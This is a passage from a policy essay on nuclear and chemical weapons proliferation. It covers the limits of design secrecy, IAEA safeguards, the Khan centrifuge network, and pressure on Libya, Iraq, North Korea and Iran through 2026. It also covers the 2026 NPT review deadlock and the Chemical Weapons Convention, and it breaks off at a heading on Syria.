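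Part of their evidence comes from the wartime project. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that building a bomb would be easy once the project had the plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at the site, but much of it came from engineering tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple.

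MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium design. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent several scientists to Los Alamos and took longer still. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was a massive effort. The four years therefore reflect a shortage of material as well as skill, and nobody can cleanly separate the two.

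Their interviews at Los Alamos and Livermore avoid that difficulty, because those laboratories had plenty of fissile material. Designers there used programs of up to a million lines on the fastest computers available, but still considered a prediction good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. They insisted that the programs could not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

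Livermore's early history supports the same conclusion. *The Less Apparent Component* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that the laboratory's staff had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge when it opened in 1952, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the newcomers were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials instead of copying ones that worked.

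Pakistan may be a better example, because it apparently did want to copy a design. According to news reports cited by Dennis, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If so, Dennis concludes, the gift did little to speed up the programme, whose staff still had to learn how to build the weapon.

None of this shows that a lack of skill can stop a government for good. Dennis calls it a "show slower" because a programme without experienced people fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, giving other governments time for diplomacy or sanctions. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and thought that South Africa had to some extent done so.

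The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, which provides partial evidence about their prediction on test bans. In 2005 the head of the American nuclear security agency told reporters for Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. But the laboratories used new experimental facilities and supercomputers to recruit and train another generation of weapons scientists, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. A test ban alone did not make the knowledge fade, which will happen only if a government stops paying to keep it.

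Disarmament would be a stronger test, but no established nuclear power has attempted it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, develops the idea of uninvention into a programme for dismantling the whole system that sustains a weapon, including its materials, skills, institutions and prestige. He concedes that a disarmed state could probably rebuild if it were determined enough and accepted the time and cost. Rebuilding would be easier for a country that kept a mature civil nuclear industry.

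Skill also spreads in ways that have little to do with publication. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded programmes to keep unemployed weapons scientists from selling their services abroad. The feared exodus to countries such as Libya and North Korea did not happen. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom they had sent to train in foreign laboratories. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American research centre, when the United States was promoting peaceful nuclear energy. Carrigan wants governments to tell international inspectors who is going where to study. This control on tacit knowledge would work as well after a design is public as before.

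### How inspectors follow the material

Under the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised not to pass them on. All other members promised not to make or acquire any. In return, all members kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Non-nuclear members complain at the treaty's periodic reviews, most recently in 2026, that the five have not kept their side of the bargain.

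Members without weapons must accept safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The method resembles a bank audit. A government declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and each plant keeps accounts. Inspectors then compare the books with what they can count, weigh and sample:

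material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and has 248 kg left. The accounts are 2 kg short, which could be due to theft or measurement error. If the plant's measurements are uncertain by 1% of the 1,000 kg that passes through, inspectors cannot rule out a loss of 10 kg from the accounts alone, and a bomb needs only several kilograms. So inspectors also use cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when the accounts look right.

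Nobody can audit a design the way inspectors audit fissile material. Copying a drawing leaves nothing missing, and a physicist can work on a bomb design on paper without using any declared material. Publication therefore does little harm to safeguards, which never depended on keeping the design secret.

Undeclared material is a greater weakness. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but governments can choose whether to sign it. The right to peaceful nuclear energy creates another gap, because a country may lawfully build much of the industry it would need for a bomb and decide later whether to make one.

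Even so, nuclear weapons have spread far less than people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. A Pentagon memo of the same year predicted eight more, for a total of twelve, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Today there are nine. The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Several other governments gave up secret programmes before they had a weapon.

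Knox and Squassoni write that most observers credit the treaty with the leading role in this, but the comparison with Kennedy's figure does not prove it. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, and the Pentagon listed other reasons governments might hold back, including cost, moral pressure and the lack of a military need. The American promise to protect allies also gave them less reason to want their own bombs.

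Later nuclear weapons programmes had more published design information than early ones and could buy better equipment, but Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that they were slower and less successful. Every dedicated weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, while only three of the ten that began later did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so controls on material may explain part of the change, though Hymans puts more weight on bad management in the countries that tried later. On either explanation, the growing public literature did not make up for whatever was holding those programmes back.

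### The proposal to publish tested designs

If material is the real barrier, perhaps governments should stop guarding the designs. Karl Muth, a lecturer at the University of Chicago, has argued for this since the early 2010s, and did so again in 2025. In *Open-Source Nukes*, he distinguishes secrecy, which keeps people from knowing how to make something, from scarcity, which keeps them from getting the ingredients. He wants strict control of fissile material to continue, but he thinks keeping 1940s technology secret is as hopeless as hiding the workings of a microwave oven, and that the attempt does harm.

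Muth argues that the harm falls mainly on people who live near secret programmes. A government that cannot look up a reliable design has to experiment, often in hidden laboratories under or near cities, and eventually has to set off test explosions. Muth therefore proposes a public online archive where nuclear powers would deposit older fission designs, but not hydrogen bombs, that they have tested and consider safe to store and handle. He compares it to Volvo's decision to let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt, which meant that other firms did not have to try out worse belts on their customers.

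Muth also fairly complains that the born-secret rule, read literally, could make a criminal of a professor who draws a crude bomb on a blackboard for undergraduates. But a legislature could narrow the rule so that it still protects engineering details and no longer covers general physics and old guesses. It could do this without publishing the design of a tested weapon.

The seat belt comparison fails because a driver is safer when other people's seat belts work, but a government is usually not safer when its enemy's bomb works. A tested design would also give readers confidence that it will work as intended, which the present public literature does not. Wellerstein thinks that gaining any such confidence has been the hardest part of designing a bomb since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union gained theirs from a very large number of test explosions. Dobson and Selden did not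 know whether their design was any good until Frank told them, but readers of an officially backed archive would know in advance that its designs worked.

Keeping bomb designs secret is useful even when fissile material is scarce, because a tested design can raise the chance that a builder who gets the material makes a working bomb. How much it raises that chance depends on the builder. Let *m* be the chance that a builder obtains enough fissile material, and *d* the chance that it can then make a working bomb. The chance that an attempt succeeds is *m* × *d*. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 1% and *d* is 20%, so the chance of success is 0.2%. If a tested design raises *d* to 80%, the chance of success rises to 0.8%, although the material is as scarce as before. Governments would have to cut *m* to 0.25% to bring the chance of success back to 0.2%.

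For a government with good scientists and ten years to work, *d* may already be close to 1, and Muth is probably right that secrecy only delays it. A group that has stolen or bought material probably has a low *d* and little time, because the police are looking for it. Decades after the experiment, Selden thought a terrorist bomb possible if the group were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Any work that a published design saves such a group reduces the skill and resources it needs. The National Security Archive, which has spent years fighting the government for nuclear records, agrees with Muth that fissile material is the main barrier, but still finds it hard to fault officials for protecting bomb designs.

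Publishing bomb designs might not bring the safety that Muth hopes for. Much of the danger in his examples comes from making fissile material. Iran's hidden site near Qom was built to enrich uranium, and the early reactor under a Chicago sports ground was not a bomb. A government that downloaded a design would still need plants to make this material, and would still hide them from inspectors and bombers. It might still test a bomb, either to convince its enemies that it had one or because it did not trust a design they had supplied. If it skipped the test, its neighbours would avoid the fallout but lose one of the few signs of a secret programme that instruments can detect from abroad.

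Muth's account of scarcity is also too weak for his argument. He attributes much of the scarcity to the uneven distribution of uranium deposits, but natural uranium is an ordinary power-station fuel that many countries mine or buy. The scarce materials are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which are made in factories. They stay scarce only while few governments have such factories, or while inspectors can monitor the ones that exist. A country that learns to build its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, can make highly enriched uranium even if other countries refuse to supply it.

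## Uranium centrifuges and pressure on governments that refuse

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium in gas form inside a tube at very high speed. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the lighter ones, including uranium-235, stay nearer the middle. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so a plant connects many of them.

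*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes two problems that centrifuges cause inspectors. First, a plant that makes reactor fuel can begin making weapons material within days, which may leave other governments no time to react. A plant large enough to supply one commercial reactor could produce enough for dozens of bombs a year. Second, centrifuge plants are hard to find. They use about as much power per square metre as a restaurant, while older enrichment plants used about sixty times as much. They also look like any other industrial building and leak so little gas that inspectors cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away.

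Centrifuges are also hard to ban because they are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. A limited ban might let a few countries enrich uranium and sell it to the rest. But a country with reactors can object that it doesn't want to depend on foreign suppliers, and independence is not very expensive. Wood and his co-authors calculate that even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, the cost of nuclear electricity would rise by less than 10%.

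In 1960 the US Secretary of State and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission began working with West European allies, who were also researching centrifuges, to put new centrifuge research under secrecy rules and export controls. The understanding they reached has remained in effect, according to the National Security Archive, but it did not stop one employee from taking the drawings.

### What the Khan network sold

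Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. He copied centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan, where he used them and his contacts in Europe to build the plant that produced the material for the country's first bomb. Later he sold old centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987. Libya and North Korea also accepted his offers, but Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation.

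The centrifuge drawings Khan stole from Urenco were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen one material or dimension over another. Urenco had abandoned the design even before the theft, as Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge and had to change its other enrichment plans to suit the stolen design.

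Libya bought the most complete package but got the least use from it. It received two sample centrifuges in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 more, according to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*. Khan's network also supplied a blueprint for a bomb. Libya tested centrifuges twice in 2002, without uranium, and had got no further when it gave up the programme. Khan said the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

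Iran was slow but persistent. It ran its first complete group of 164 connected centrifuges in April 2006, nineteen years after the first delivery. Its engineers knew that Khan's model was poor, but they could not test a new design until 2009. By 2014 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

North Korea made the most of Khan's help. Khan gave it 24 centrifuges and some instruments, and its engineers visited his laboratory, according to Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*. It copied the better of the two Pakistani models and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant with 2,000 centrifuges, as Arms Control Wonk reported in *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010). The first bomb North Korea tested, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not speed up that test.

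Montgomery considers the spread of centrifuges, on balance, a success for non-proliferation. The bad design slowed everyone who used it. The buyers all needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. British and American agents had also penetrated the network deeply enough to follow one shipment bound for Libya from the factory. His verdict seems generous, since Pakistan and North Korea both acquired nuclear weapons and working enrichment plants. But buying the design saved Khan's customers much less time than they had hoped.

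Khan sold his designs privately, so they are an imperfect test of what publication does. His customers got more than readers of a public file would, because he also sold them parts and advice. They still struggled, which is good evidence that a design does not remove most of the difficulty. But governments that buy help are often the ones least able to do the work themselves, so better-organised readers might get further. A private sale also involves few buyers and a seller whom agents can watch and police can arrest, whereas publication gives every government the design at once, and downloading it leaves no shipment to follow. Readers can also correct one another's copies, while Khan's customers each had to find the same mistakes separately.

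### Whether countries need a supplier

Stopping people like Khan would achieve less if countries could build centrifuges on their own. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly all of them now can. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the State Department, studied the history of about twenty national programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and used declassified American and British government studies.

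One of those American efforts resembled the bomb-design experiment at Livermore. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped develop a simple centrifuge while a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, and American officials persuaded him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia. The Atomic Energy Commission then paid Union Carbide to develop the machine further, partly to find out how easily other countries could do so. In Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive cites, no more than 15 people mastered it within 15 months. According to the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, a company report concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, although a less developed country would need foreign help to do it quickly.

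Kemp thinks a small centrifuge plant would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he says it could make enough material for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and cost as little as $20 million. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen of twenty countries built their plants without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a slightly higher figure, fourteen countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal resources.

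Kemp would keep export controls. They force a country to develop the technology at home and spend time finding its own mistakes, and they can keep it from building the most efficient machines. But he doubts they can stop a determined government, and he would put more effort into addressing the reasons governments want a bomb, such as fear of an enemy or the wish for prestige.

Much of Montgomery's history of the Khan network is compatible with Kemp's view, even though it looks like a rebuttal. Khan sold a complicated centrifuge that depended on parts from abroad, while Kemp is writing about a simple one. Montgomery uses Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed the simpler type themselves. Khan's customers may have failed partly because they bought his design instead of starting with an easier one.

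The evidence for Kemp's view comes from governments that started a centrifuge programme, which had probably judged that they could manage it, so it is weaker evidence about countries that never tried. Kemp also accepts one large obstacle. A state "must know how to run a research and development program", he told MIT News in *3 Questions*, and he thinks that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Hymans blamed bad management for the slow progress of later bomb programmes generally, so this obstacle may be common. Every team in Kemp's history worked for a government or with its support, so his small numbers do not show that a private group could get the uranium, convert it to gas and run a plant for years without anyone noticing.

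Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agreed with Kemp about the technology but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote that only nine states were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. Many more could have tried, including Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built weapons. This suggests that most governments hold back for reasons other than a lack of technical ability, which leaves the question of what to do about the few that don't hold back.

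### How coercion is meant to work

Jentleson and Whytock expect coercive persuasion to work when

cost of refusing + benefit of complying > benefit of refusing + cost of complying

Threats and sanctions raise the penalty for refusing, and offers such as trade or diplomatic recognition raise the reward for complying. The risk of complying is easy to overlook. A ruler who thinks that disarming will lead to his overthrow has a very strong reason to refuse, and heavier threats may only convince him that he is right.

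For this reason Jentleson and Whytock want the demand limited to a change of policy, not of regime. They also want each concession tied to a reward, so that neither side gives something up for nothing. The threat has to be believable, which takes more than a strong army. The result also depends on politics inside the target country. Sanctions can help a ruler by giving him a foreign enemy to blame, but they can also turn businessmen and officials against his policy.

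Pressure on governments does not usually succeed. Jentleson and Whytock cite an earlier set of case studies, all of American pressure on weaker opponents, in which only 32% of attempts succeeded.

### Libya

Libya is their best example of success, although it took more than twenty years. In the 1980s the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Libya and, in 1986, bombed it. European governments gave little support, and the attack helped the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, rally people behind him. It may also have provoked further terrorism, including the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people.

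The next two administrations worked through the United Nations, whose sanctions did more damage and were harder to dismiss as an American vendetta. Gaddafi moderated some of his behaviour but kept his weapons programmes. In 1999 he surrendered two Lockerbie suspects for trial, after the UN Secretary-General passed on assurances that nobody would use the trial to undermine the Libyan government. Secret talks with the United States and Britain began a month later.

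Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to admit inspectors. Vice President Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq. The timing supports him, since American troops had captured Saddam Hussein six days earlier. But Martin Indyk, who led the American side in talks with Libya in 1999, said that Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes in the first round, almost four years before the invasion. The Americans put the offer aside to settle the Lockerbie case first. Indyk's account suggests that Gaddafi regarded the programme as something to trade, but it doesn't show that he had already decided to disarm, because he went on to order thousands of centrifuges.

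Jentleson and Whytock think the war in Iraq may have focused Qaddafi's attention, but they give more weight to sanctions and bargaining. Libya had money, since its oil revenue had roughly doubled after 1998, but it lacked equipment for its oil industry. American companies had built much of that industry, and the head of the national oil company described searching junkyards for parts to recondition. The sanctions therefore used a shortage of oil equipment as pressure to stop a nuclear programme, which would have been possible however much Libya knew about centrifuges.

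Intelligence mattered too. In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, at the Italian port of Taranto. After the seizure, Libyan officials could no longer play down what they had bought, and they soon let British and American experts visit the sites.

Anyone who wants to copy the method faces two difficulties. First, nobody seems to have given Libya an ultimatum. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) notes that the Bush administration made no explicit threat and set no deadline. Second, rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed Gaddafi in 2011. NATO intervened because of his attacks on an uprising, not his old weapons programmes, but other rulers could reasonably conclude that the assurances of 2003 had protected him for only eight years.

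### The strike on Iraq's reactor

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The attack has a reputation for complete success because Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor set off a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The strike also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. She infers that a preventive attack can increase the long-term risk from the country attacked.

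The reactor may not have been much of a danger. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, by Reiter, argues that it was poorly suited to making plutonium. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center describes it as a way for Iraqis to gain experience that they could later use in a better reactor without inspectors. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have started a weapons programme even without the attack. But the bombing did not remove the know-how or the motive. Iraq turned to enrichment, which was easier to hide, and by 1991 it had built and tested a modified Urenco centrifuge with help from disaffected German engineers. The programme ended only after a much larger war and years of intrusive inspections.

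### North Korea's refusal

North Korea has faced threats, sanctions and offers for longer than Libya did, and it has kept its weapons. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two large power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and nobody finished the reactors. When Hecker visited in 2010, his hosts told him they were building a much smaller reactor of their own. By then the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested two bombs.

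The terms in Jentleson and Whytock's inequality help explain North Korea's refusal. Sanctions hurt the government less because it had little trade with the West to lose and China kept its economy going. A threat to attack was hard to make credible because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. The government also had much to gain from a bomb because it thought the United States wanted to destroy it. President Bush gave it more reason to think so when he grouped North Korea with Iraq and Iran as an "axis of evil" in 2002 and invaded Iraq the next year. After NATO began bombing Libya in 2011, the North Korean foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament an invasion tactic.

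Coercion also became harder over time. MIT News reported in 2013 that analysts had found signs of a domestic centrifuge industry in North Korea by studying its propaganda, its leaders' travel schedules and official awards to workers. A country that makes its own parts no longer has to order them through a network that foreign agents can penetrate. Once it also has bombs, a strike against its factories risks nuclear retaliation.

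### Iran after the strikes

Governments have tried almost every kind of pressure on Iran. An opposition group revealed its secret nuclear plants in 2002, and the next year Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with European governments. It resumed in 2006 and continued after the UN Security Council demanded that it stop. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, later damaged centrifuges at its main enrichment plant. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. Inspectors found that Iran was complying, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits step by step in 2019. It eventually enriched uranium to 60%, which takes comparatively little further work to bring to weapons grade.

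On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing the country that morning. The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again, as Al-Monitor reports in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

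Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only Bushehr, an undamaged power station. They have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that the attackers bombed.

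The enriched uranium is a bigger worry. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock nearest weapons grade at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026 the agency reported that it could not establish how much remains, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Some of the material may be under rubble, and some may have been moved before the attack. Iran has not told the agency what happened to it.

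Iranian officials cite security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information as their reasons for refusing inspections, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents inspections. The IAEA has asked Iran to consider "incremental steps", Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

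The strikes therefore delayed Iran's program but weakened monitoring. Before them, Iran had thousands of working centrifuges, and inspectors knew the size of its declared stock of enriched uranium to a fraction of a kilogram. Now Iran has far less known capacity, and inspectors cannot tell whether a small hidden plant is enriching the missing stock further. This doesn't prove that Iran is building a bomb. But a few hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium is easy to store, and a plant starting from it could be much smaller than one starting from natural uranium. Iranian engineers also still know how to make centrifuges. The outcome depends on whether Iran's leaders think pursuing a bomb is more dangerous than going without one, which satellite pictures of ruined buildings can't show.

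### The deadlock at the 2026 treaty review

The dispute over Iran spread to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members meet roughly every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed to produce one, as had those of 2015 and 2022.

The main obstacle was a paragraph in the draft that included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping criticism of Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran would not accept the line, and objected that an earlier passage about the attacks on its facilities had been removed. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had already cut the longer passages on both subjects to try to reach a compromise, and he finally decided not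 to put the document to the delegates. He then proposed a modest agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Both sides appealed to the same bargain. Many governments wanted the conference to record that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran and its supporters answered that two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities under international safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons. They argued, in effect, that members have less reason to accept inspections under the treaty if inspections don't protect them from attack. That argument would be stronger if Iran had complied with its safeguards agreement, but other governments with enrichment plants can still see its merit.

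A failed review conference does not end the treaty or release any state from it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings cannot ignore regional disputes but should not focus on them. Viet was more pessimistic and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In practice, such a failure may weaken coercion more than inspections. UN sanctions on Libya worked partly because governments that disliked American policy enforced them anyway. Governments that regard the bombing of Iran as the greater offence are less likely to help with the next round of pressure.

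### Who gives in to pressure

Individual cases such as Libya and Iran cannot show how often pressure works, and the overall success rate of sanctions is misleading too. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that sanctions are most effective as a threat, before anyone imposes them. Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened to cut off aid to countries that seek nuclear weapons. Leaders who depend on the United States for trade or protection can foresee the penalty and do not start a weapons programme. Those who start anyway can mostly withstand the penalty, so sanctions against existing programmes usually fail.

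An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five go ahead, and sanctions make one of them stop. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed gives a success rate of one in five, or 20%, but the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments, or 80%.

Miller tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters countries from seeking nuclear weapons. He used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a record he compiled of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that countries more dependent on the United States became less likely to begin a weapons programme once the threat was credible, but sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way. This evidence cannot fully separate fear of sanctions from other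 effects of being an American ally, such as protection.

Research on military attacks faces a similar difficulty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either if the two had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic and if their foreign policies were far apart. These results explain which states become targets, but they don't show whether bombing works. They also suggest why bombing so seldom persuades the target government, since a government that has already fought the attacker has little reason to believe its assurances. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare. A few cases chosen by worried enemies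 are a poor basis for estimating how an attack affects a typical programme.

These methods require an identifiable government with something to lose. Gaddafi wanted American oil technology, and he could order his officials to hand over the centrifuges. North Korea's leaders, who had less to lose, were more afraid of giving in. Private individuals are even harder to pressure. When Khan confessed on television in 2004 to selling nuclear technology, Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and the United States, which wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, did not punish the country. Still, Khan's identity was known, and his government could confine him to his house. Governments may not be able to identify someone who has only downloaded a design, and that person has no oil industry to sanction or enrichment plant to bomb.

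## Chemical weapons: a ban on agents that are already known

Chemical weapons don't require any material as scarce as enriched uranium. Armies used chlorine and mustard gas in the First World War, and German chemists discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938. The basic chemistry was published decades ago, and many of the ingredients are sold for ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore regulates what people do with chemicals that a competent chemist may already know how to make, because it could not depend on secrecy.

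An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned only the use of these weapons in war. Many governments kept stockpiles in case an enemy broke the rule. Iraq broke it repeatedly in the 1980s, against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens.

### How the Convention works

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. The definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical and the ingredients for making it, unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. The same cylinder of chlorine that a waterworks can legally hold becomes a chemical weapon if a helicopter crew drops it on a village.

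This definition by purpose also covers substances that nobody had invented when negotiators wrote the treaty. But inspectors can't see intentions, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments must report. A poison on none of these lists is still illegal as a weapon. Companies declare their work with listed chemicals to a national authority, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. Large plants making many unlisted organic chemicals must also report, because their owners could convert some of these plants to weapons production.

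Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check that the declarations are true. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | Peaceful use of the chemicals | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Very little, mostly research, medicine and protection | 11 |
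| Schedule 2 | Some, usually on a modest scale | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Ordinary industrial production | 130 |

Several thousand plants fall into the last group, so an average one is likely to go decades between visits. Routine inspections make it risky for a government to misuse a declared factory, but they are unlikely to reveal a secret workshop.

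If a member of the Convention suspects that another has a secret site, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on that member's territory. The accused government may shield unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. On paper this is far stronger than anything in the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections. Yet no member asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it would look foolish if the inspectors arrived after somebody had moved the evidence. The power to demand inspections may have deterred some cheating, but there is little evidence either way because nobody has used it.

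### What members destroyed

The Convention's 193 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). The United States finished last, on 7 July of that year. Eight countries had together declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, largely because destroying old munitions safely is slow and expensive.

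This record is evidence against the claim that treaties cannot restrain anyone once a design is public, because governments gave up weapons that they already had and knew how to make. The sacrifice was fairly small, though. Russia and the United States kept their nuclear weapons, and gas is much less useful against soldiers with masks and protective suits than against unprotected civilians.

Four countries remain outside the treaty. The OPCW (2025) recorded that Israel had signed but not ratified it, and that South Sudan had not signed, when both sent observers to its November 2025 conference. Egypt and North Korea have not signed either. In 2017 assassins in Malaysia used the nerve agent VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader.

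Some chemical weapons also outlast the governments that made them. Japan abandoned chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, according to the OPCW statement.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

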